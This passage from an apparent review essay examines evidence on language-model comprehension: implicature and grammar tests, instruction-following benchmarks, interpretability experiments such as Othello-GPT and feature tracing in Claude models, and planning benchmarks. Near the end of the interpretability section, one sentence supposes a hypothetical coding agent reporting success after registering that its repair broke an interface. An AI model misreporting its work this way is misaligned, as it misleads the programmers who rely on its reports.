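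*Entertain, then Cancel* also quotes figures from a 2026 study by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues for Qwen3-8B, a small public model. The model recognised every implicature of the "some" type without reasoning, and 80.4% of them with a short reasoning budget. On implicatures from real conversations, it scored only 42.0% without reasoning and 38.0% with it, so textbook examples like the "some" type evidently make comprehension look better than it is.

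A model may answer literally even when it has noticed the implied meaning. The title *Entertain, then Cancel* suggests a model that considers the implied reading and then drops it, as a logician might. Training on mathematics presumably rewards this habit, but it would be unhelpful in an agent, because a programmer who mentions that some tests pass probably wants the agent to look for the ones that fail.

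### Who deceived whom

Implied meaning is hard partly because people disagree about it. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, therefore tried to keep their questions simple. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". They put such questions to seven models and 400 people, and repeated each question to see whether the answers stayed the same.

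On average, the models did no better than chance, and they changed their answers more often than people did. Dentella and colleagues concluded that models lack a mechanism for building the meaning of a sentence from its parts. But scores varied widely between models. GPT-4 scored 83%, while Llama 2 and Falcon, two public models, scored 66%. GPT-4 still did worse than the 51 people who made no mistakes.

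*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 120 people and let only half of them look back at the statement while answering. It also tested two newer OpenAI models. An earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures for one-word answers from the two best older models.

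| Who answered | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| People who could not reread | 73% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People who could reread | 85% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues think it is better to compare models with people who couldn't reread, because listeners rarely get to replay a sentence. That comparison favors the models, which can draw on the whole text at every step. For written instructions, it makes more sense to compare them with people who can reread, and by that standard GPT-4 was slightly behind and GPT-5 is ahead. The perfect scores could partly reflect memory, because the questions were public before OpenAI released GPT-5. Memory has inflated scores before, on a programming test described in The Yale Review. GPT-4 did very well on questions from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

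The original marking was also doubtful. Rakshit and colleagues had a new group of people judge 840 of the models' longer answers. At least 80% of the judges accepted 191 answers that Dentella and colleagues had marked wrong, and rejected 54 that Dentella and colleagues had marked right.

Rakshit and colleagues also found that Llama 2 gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on every question, even though its written answers were often wrong. They take this as evidence that the usual test underestimates the model. They seem right about what the model had learned, but that is little help to a user, who sees only the written answer.

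In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including several members of the original team, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on stranger sentences. The model accepted "More women have finished university than he has", which sounds fine but makes no sense, because it compares a number of women with a single man. When they asked for a clearly ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote one that was surreal but grammatical.

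The first mistake doesn't distinguish the model from people. Participants in the study by Goldberg and colleagues rated the grammaticality of "More people have been to Russia than I have" at 4.85 out of 7 on average. The second mistake is more informative, because anyone could satisfy the request by listing random words. The model apparently confused odd meaning with bad grammar, and the instruction depended on that distinction. However, this result comes from one model, and Murphy and colleagues ran each prompt only a few times.

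Rakshit and colleagues found a case in which models did adjust to such a distinction. They asked GPT-4o to rate seven difficult sentences, and its ratings correlated fairly well with those of ordinary people (r = 0.60). When they asked it to judge as a linguist who studies everyday usage, the correlation rose to 0.89. When they asked it to judge as a linguist who studies formal rules of syntax, it agreed with that school's official answer on five of the seven sentences, as did GPT-5.1. The model's judgements shifted in the appropriate direction when the standard in the instruction changed and the type of sentence stayed the same. Seven sentences are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

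### What instruction-following scores measure

Tests of instruction following avoid disputes about marking by using constraints that a program can check. IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, made this method standard. Suppose a programmer asks the login agent for a report in exactly three paragraphs and fewer than 120 words, with the word "interface" exactly once and no commas. For each of the m constraints, a short program returns c_j(y) = 1 if the answer y meets it and 0 otherwise. Two scores are common:

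$$S_{\text{all}}(y)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}c_j(y),\qquad S_{\text{each}}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j(y)$$

A report that breaks only the rule about commas gets 0 on the first score and 0.75 on the second. The first score also falls quickly as constraints are added. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all four 66% of the time and all six in a longer list 53%.

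These tests measure a sensitivity to meaning that the early experiments failed to find. If the programmer changes "three paragraphs" to "four", a correct answer has to change too. But the program checks only the form of the answer, so a false report could get full marks, as could three one-word paragraphs reading "Login", "Interface" and "Cheese".

The checks also don't account for why someone set a constraint. The programmer may have banned commas because the report will go into a spreadsheet file that uses commas to separate columns. An assistant who understood this might warn that paragraph breaks could cause trouble there too. A model gets no credit for such a warning, and would lose marks if the warning contained a comma.

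IFBench, from 2025, keeps the method but uses constraints that models are less likely to have been trained on, which makes it harder for a model to score well by learning a fixed list. A model can still be trained to meet checkable constraints in general, as Amazon's was before its score rose. That gain is useful to anyone who needs a particular format, but it doesn't show that the model got better at working out what people want.

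*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on eight types of instruction that conflict with habits they acquire in training. Some ask for code without comments, deliberately wrong answers or a text with three typing errors. Others contain a false assumption that the model should notice. A model that only produced the most typical response would add comments to the code and write the text without errors. The researchers concede that many of these requests have no practical use and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test.

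Success on such a test is better evidence of comprehension than success with familiar requests, since habit alone would give the wrong result. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model heavily trained to avoid false statements might understand that the user wants a wrong answer and still give the right one. That would be a failure of compliance rather than comprehension. Murphy's request for an ungrammatical sentence raises the same difficulty.

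Most tests give the whole instruction at once, but users often add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models received the same information in both versions, so trouble with individual sentences can't explain the drop. They often filled in missing details too early to produce a full answer, then kept relying on that answer after later messages had made it wrong. Most of the loss came from greater variation between attempts, while the best attempts got only somewhat worse.

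Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and training can reduce the problem. Amazon's staged conversations helped, though its model still failed many multi-turn tasks. In the login repair, the risk would arise if the programmer mentioned the public interface only after seeing a first attempt. The agent might obey the restriction in its next edit but leave in an input it had already added.

### Explaining a concept and using it

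People can usually understand more than they can produce, as when they read a novel they couldn't have written. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that the reverse is often true of models. The models of the time, including GPT-4, could match or beat people at producing answers but did worse at choosing the right answer from a list or answering questions about text they had written. The size of the gap depends on how difficult the questions are, and tempting wrong answers can make choosing from a list harder than writing an answer.

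*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by a team that included Marina Mancoridis and Keyon Vafa, explains why a gap like this undermines ordinary tests. An exam samples a few uses of a concept and assumes that a student who gets them right can manage the rest. Let f* be the correct way to apply a concept, and let F_h be the set of all the ways people apply it, rightly or wrongly. A set K of "keystone" questions is adequate for people if

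$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in K\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

So anyone who answers all the questions in K correctly has the concept. But a model may misapply concepts in ways no person would, which puts it outside F_h, and then correct answers to K don't show that it has the concept. For example, a model might explain that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme and then pick a word that doesn't rhyme, which a person who could give that explanation would almost never do. The team calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Russian story, and reports that it is pervasive.

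The argument gives good reason to distrust exams written for people, including many of the tests on which companies compare models with professionals. It doesn't show that a model lacks a concept if the model also succeeds when researchers directly test whether it can use that concept. The argument may also overestimate how well people apply concepts they can define, since many physics students can state Newton's laws and still wrongly predict the path of a falling object. A correct definition of "public interface" from the login agent would be little evidence that it understands the term. A programmer would learn more by showing it ten edits and asking which would break other programs.

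*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) applies a similar idea to physics. It criticises people for accepting the parrot description without precise experiments. The researchers represented physical concepts as changes in grids of cells, and asked models to work out the rule behind each change and name the concept. Models that could describe these concepts well in words often failed to recognise them in the grids.

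This suggests that the verbal descriptions relied heavily on familiar text, but the grids also demand spatial skills that have little to do with physics. The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles, and models have since become much better at this kind of puzzle. Murphy and colleagues mention the high score of OpenAI's o3 and critics who attribute it to stored knowledge and a large search rather than intelligence. Whatever the reason for the improvement, poor grid results from early 2025 are weak evidence about current models.

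### What the mistakes have in common

A model that relies on shallow cues should make mistakes when something irrelevant to the meaning changes, such as the order of the options, while a model that partly understands should make them mainly where the meaning is difficult, and perhaps where people make them too. Models made both kinds of mistakes in the experiments.

About 40% of the questions that Dentella and colleagues asked involved kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, it's natural to assume that Alice kissed Mary back, but the researchers marked this as an error. People made more mistakes on these questions than on the others, as did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models, and Llama 2 gave its correct answers less confidently. These mistakes come from adding plausible information about the situation, so they fit a partial grasp of meaning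 better than no grasp at all. They don't prove it, though, because a model could have learned that "kissed" and "kissed back" tend to occur together.

T0++'s 78% score on a question about grammar supports the opposite conclusion, as do the irrelevant prompts that produced even numbers. People do what a misleading question asks, and nothing in these experiments suggests that an unrelated sentence would make them prefer even numbers. But such prompts come from a deliberate search for weaknesses, and nobody can run a comparable search on a person, so the comparison is less clear than it looks.

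Another way to tell the two apart is to check whether a system's mistakes are consistent with each other. Vafa describes an example in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave correct routes 99% of the time. When they tried to draw the map that its answers implied, they found invented roads and jumps across Central Park, and the map changed from one turn to the next. A taxi driver with an old map would also make mistakes, but many of them would come from the same closed street.

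That model had learned only from directions, so it doesn't show how coherent a large chatbot's answers are. But a programmer could test the login agent the same way, by asking in several ways what happens if `log_in` gains a required third input. The agent might say that existing programs will break, then approve an edit that adds the input, then predict that a program passing only two inputs will still run. Each answer would sound reasonable alone, but together they would show that the agent had no stable grasp of the restriction.

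## What the inside of a model shows about meaning

Vafa and his colleagues drew the Manhattan model's map, with its invented roads, from the model's answers alone. The errors in those answers could have come from either a faulty map or a good map on which the model kept losing track of its position. Finding out which requires looking at the network's internal states.

When a network processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates that list in every layer. The Manhattan model has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

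### Reading a state and changing it

The usual tool for reading internal states is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. To study the login agent, researchers could record its states as it reads many instructions, label each one by whether "interface" meant a set of functions or a page on a screen, and train a probe to recover the labels. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the state x by a matrix W and turns the results into probabilities:

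$$p(x)=\text{softmax}(Wx)$$

If the probe works on new instructions, the states contain the information, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. Similarly, a program may write a value to a log file that no other part of the program reads, so changing the value there doesn't affect what the program does. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from cruder information in the states.

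To test whether the network uses a state, researchers change the state and let the network continue running. If they change the login agent's state so that the probe reads "page" instead of "functions", and the agent then starts renaming the inputs of `log_in`, the state was guiding the agent's edit.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on a small network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore alter squares far from the new disc.

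The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of square names such as "E3" or "D6". It received no rules and no picture of the board, and learned only to predict the next name. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

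Next, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Guessing "empty" every time would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one more layer was wrong on only 1.7%. It was still wrong on over 25% when trained on the untrained network, so the extra layer alone can't explain the result.

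Li and colleagues then edited the board. They took a game in progress, chose one square and adjusted the internal state x until the probe reported a different disc there:

$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here B′ is the board with the one square changed, L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers tended to restore the original disc from information the edit hadn't reached.

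Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A table of which moves tend to follow which would not cover such boards, so the network seems to compute legal moves from something that works like a board.

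Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe does recover the board if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information, since the network may use different categories from the researcher.

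Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without labelled examples. So the result doesn't depend on one network design, but it may depend on the game. An Othello board has only 64 squares, the moves determine it completely, and knowing the board is almost all that is needed to predict a legal move. Very little ordinary text has these properties.

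### A good map, badly used

Manhattan is a harder case because its streets are irregular and a traveller also has to reach a destination. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether their model had an accurate map but made occasional errors. They took routes from the true map, added random errors at the model's error rate, and reconstructed a map from the results. This map was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the model's routes, so they concluded that the model's own map was incoherent.

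Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found that its slips are not random, contrary to what that comparison assumes. At the best layer, they could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its real position and adding the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The model's next turn was then correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with a randomly chosen intersection.

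They found the streets too, though less clearly. For about 77% of the streets they tested, inserting an intersection and a turn strengthened the pattern for the correct next intersection more than any other. The model also had a state that encoded the direction of the destination, like a compass. When they removed this state, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

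The errors came from how the model stores its map. It packs patterns for 4,516 intersections into a small part of its 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. Usually the signal for the current position is strong enough to stand out. But the model had trained on journeys that started about nine moves from their goal, while half of the test journeys started 32 or more away. The signal weakened far from the goal and late in a journey, and the pattern for a wrong intersection could override it. The model then made a turn that would have been legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a test that kept forcing the taxi off course, successful arrivals rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the model had other difficulties on that test besides confusing intersections.

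This reply applies only to the model trained on random walks. In the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% to 17% of intersections reliably, presumably because following the quickest routes requires less of a map. The original criticism largely stands for those models.

A second study from Vafa's group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. The researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to related physics tasks, it failed to apply Newton's laws. It behaved as if it had learned different rules of thumb for different tasks. Beckmann and colleagues studied only the taxi models, so their finding isn't evidence that the planetary model learned Newton's laws.

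A model can therefore predict well or navigate badly whether it has a faithful map or almost none. If the login agent edited the public interface, that wouldn't show that it had never represented the restriction. It might have represented the restriction early in a long session and lost track of it later, as the taxi did.

### Dallas, and "small" in three languages

Othello-GPT and the taxi model each learned one small world. A chatbot learns from text on all kinds of subjects, and nobody can write down the "board" that its states should match. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produces its answers. They built a more readable stand-in for the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a single concept, and traced which features influenced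 which. They then checked their findings by altering the features in the original model.

In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing showed that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the word "Texas" wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That is hard to explain by an association between Dallas and Austin, which often occur together in text. But the tracing also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used this association as well as identifying the state.

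*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes a test in which the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The paper reports both features specific to one language and features shared across languages, with the shared ones more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This bears on the claim that models handle only form, because the three words for "small" have no letters in common, so a feature that responds to all of them doesn't depend on spelling. The feature could still reflect the similar contexts in which the words appear in their languages, which is the kind of evidence that Bender and Koller thought might be enough for translation without understanding.

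Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in network only approximates the model and leaves some of the computation unexplained, including how the model selects which earlier tokens to use. The published cases show that such steps occur in a chatbot, but not how often its answers depend on them.

### Where a task sits in the network

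An instruction might mention things like Dallas and Texas, but it also specifies what to do with them. Eric Todd and colleagues looked for how models represent the task itself in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave models a few solved examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and recorded the activity of a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When they added this activity to the model's state on a new prompt, the model carried out the task without any examples. The model had apparently extracted something like "give the opposite" that didn't depend on the particular words in the examples. The tasks were very simple, though, and an instruction like "repair this without changing that" is unlikely to fit into a single vector.

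*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Juyeon Heo and colleagues, 2024) reported that a single direction in a model's internal states, measured before the model had written anything, predicted whether its answer would satisfy the instruction. Moving the state along this direction improved compliance. The details suggest that the direction doesn't measure comprehension. It carried over to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, and it seemed to reflect how the prompt was worded more than how hard the instruction was. A programmer could perhaps use it to choose between two wordings of a request, but it wouldn't show that the agent knew what "interface" meant.

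### Words the model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a more general way to read a chatbot's states. They worked at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool measures how a small change to an internal state would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts:

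$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the state in layer ℓ at token t, t′ is the same token or a later one, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into word scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to write, whether or not it writes them this time.

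For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also tested whether the same swap would work on different questions. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over a wider set that included months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and swaps involving numbers worked poorly.

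Some of the experiments used instructions directly. In one, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The target words almost never appeared without such an instruction. Telling the model to ignore something sometimes made it appear, but less often than telling the model to think about it. So the instructions controlled the internal states in roughly the right direction, but imperfectly.

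Another prompt described some earlier choices between A and B, said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the final full stop, the list contained words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging these reversed the model's choice. This is close to what one would want to find in the login agent, a state that records what the instruction requires in this situation and determines what the model does next.

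Some of what the model does doesn't depend on these states. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these states. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in and "Bonjour" when asked for that language's word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge grammar, classify sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

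These results roughly match the division between fluency and the more demanding kinds of comprehension. They also suggest why some comprehension tests are too easy. A model can label a sentence or pick out a phrase without the states it needs to combine one inference with another.

### What outside critics found

Anthropic studied its own models, whose parameters outsiders can't inspect, so independent checks matter more than usual. It invited several, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the work with two junior colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, a public model. He says there is overwhelming evidence that models keep intermediate results in a form that many parts of the network can use.

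His own results were more mixed. The multilingual experiments worked, and the "think about this" instructions had moderate success. The arithmetic and rhyming experiments failed, which he attributes to possible mistakes or a weaker model. For two-step facts, swapping the intermediate step worked less well than swapping the answer.

That last result allows a simpler explanation. The patterns for France and Paris may overlap, so that inserting "France" also inserts a little "Paris" and the model doesn't need a second step. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect markedly earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the answer from the intermediate. The simpler explanation therefore seems wrong for Sonnet but may be right for Nanda's questions on Qwen.

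The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom Anthropic didn't invite, is much less impressed. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he objects that the tool finds states by their tendency to produce words, so they would be expected to control what the model reports. He also doubts that models in general have the distinct early, middle and late layers that Gurnee and colleagues describe. His evidence for this is someone else's inexact replication, but Nanda also saw a less tidy pattern in Qwen.

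Hoel mainly objects to the comparison with consciousness, but whether models comprehend doesn't depend on that comparison. His first objection does weaken the experiments in which the model simply names what it was "thinking" of. It weakens the spider experiment less, because a tendency to write "spider" doesn't by itself explain why the number of legs in the model's answer changes. He grants that the property may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

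The tool also misses a great deal, since the states it picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. In its basic form, it can find only concepts named by a single token, so it might find "interface" but could not find "public interface".

### Which parts of the 2021 definition are affected

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness write in the invited commentary that these results point strongly away from the view of models as stochastic parrots, "capable of regurgitating learned associations and nothing more". The results are strong evidence against that view, but it isn't quite what Bender and her co-authors wrote.

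"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Read literally, this is false of Othello-GPT and one of the taxi models, which contain something that matches their worlds and use it to choose the next token. The evidence for chatbots is more scattered. Editing a chatbot's features for Texas or the spider changes the answers that depend on them, so chatbots have at least pieces of a world model. Nobody has shown that these pieces form a coherent whole, and the planetary orbits example is a reason not to assume they do. These findings don't refute Salvaggio's narrower reading, which concerns the current state of the world. If Texas moved its capital tomorrow, the features for Texas would still lead to Austin until someone retrained the model or gave it the news.

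The evidence on "the reader's state of mind" is much thinner. Gurnee and colleagues report that after post-training, words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety become active while the model is still reading the user's message. This shows some response to the user, but not that the model estimates what the user believes or wants. A better test would be to find a state that encodes, say, whether the programmer knows what a database is, change it, and see whether the agent's explanation becomes simpler. If it did, that would contradict this part of the definition as directly as the edited board contradicts the other part.

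Probing is less able to settle whether any of these states are about the world in the sense that Bender and Koller require. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi model meets two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation: its states mirror the structure of the streets, and the model uses that structure. But the researchers, not the model, matched the states to Manhattan. The model received only turns and numbered places, so someone who thinks that meaning needs contact with actual streets will say that it has a diagram of its training data, and more probing won't resolve that disagreement.

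If the test for intent is accountability, as the 2021 paper suggests, then intent is even further beyond what a probe can show. A probe could perhaps show that the login agent, when it reported success, had registered that its repair broke the interface, but not who is accountable for the report.

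## How models plan towards a goal

When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out "Texas" on the way from Dallas to Austin, it takes one intermediate step within a single answer. The login instruction takes many steps, and an agent has to choose the early ones to prepare for the later ones. "Planning" can mean choosing a later word before writing the words that lead up to it, writing out a list of steps before acting, or changing the steps after an unexpected result. Each ability needs its own evidence, because a model could be good at rhyming couplets and still be unable to choose a next step after a failed test.

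### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing a line of verse or searches for one only when it reaches the end, as a system that only looks for a likely next word would. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

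When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a starving" doesn't make sense before "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One poem about boxes of books originally continued "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With the "green" features inserted, the line became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

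Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so several teams have looked for the same behaviour in public models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this kind of planning. An internal state must cause the model to write a particular later word, and it must also shape the words before that one so that the later word fits. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have a state for "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so only the first condition holds. Both can hold for "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" for "accountant" to fit. The two smallest versions of Alibaba's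 Qwen-3 always wrote "a", but the 14-billion-parameter version usually chose "an" correctly, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

Couplets were harder for these models. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme of the second line by altering the rhyme features at the end of the first, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. The models usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only once they detected that the second was about to end. They sometimes planned a short phrase such as "in the night", but hardly ever a whole line.

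Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 public models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took couplets that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the last word again. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. The researchers could also redirect a line partway through. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, preferred to continue "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "rain", it preferred "sun and rain".

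Maar and colleagues call this planning universal, but their result depends on where they intervened. They mostly altered the model's state at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. A model that doesn't plan ahead and only uses that word as it writes would also respond to the change. Altering the state at the line break, where Haiku represented its candidate words, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

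Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed that this difference matters. In the largest models of three families, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it from there. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same replacement on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. It changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. He treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation, because his models were much smaller.

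Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B show that a next-token predictor can choose a word well in advance. But many models don't seem to plan this way, and the plans extend only to the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. The training text supplies the correct earlier words at each position, so a model never has to continue from its own bad choice, as it does in reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in post-trained models than in the pretrained versions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

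### A plan that a program can check

A written plan is easier to study, because a program can check whether it works. Researchers in automated planning describe a problem by its initial state, its goal and the available actions. A state s is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must hold before anyone can take it. It also makes some facts true, add(a), and others false, del(a):

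$$s'=(s\setminus\text{del}(a))\cup\text{add}(a)\qquad\text{if }\text{pre}(a)\subseteq s$$

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal.

Suppose that blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can hold one block at a time. The rules, which *ARBOR* (2026) reprints from a standard test, allow it to pick up a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of that block. This plan works:

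1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Putting A on B right after step 2 would achieve part of the goal, but the hand would then have to take A off again before it could move B. Even with three blocks, a planner has to consider what each action will prevent later.

PlanBench, a test that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, presents problems like this one in ordinary English. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions and relations but keeps the structure, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one version of the vocabulary, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The six-step plan still works once it is translated. The model tested in *Chasing Progress,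 Not Perfection* had trained on problems with the ordinary names, and it produced no valid plans for the renamed ones. It tended to return actions from the original blocks world instead of using the new vocabulary, much as a parrot would.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have largely overcome this. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a public model, does well on both versions, though its correct answers to renamed problems typically take 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

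PlanBench is also too easy to distinguish current models. Its blocks problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. These include problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received a formal description of each problem and had no tools. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers compared the models with specialised planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. They then replaced every name in the problems with a random string and repeated the test.

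| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead depends on the test conditions. Each planner had half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem, while the models ran on far more powerful hardware. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that specialised planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan.

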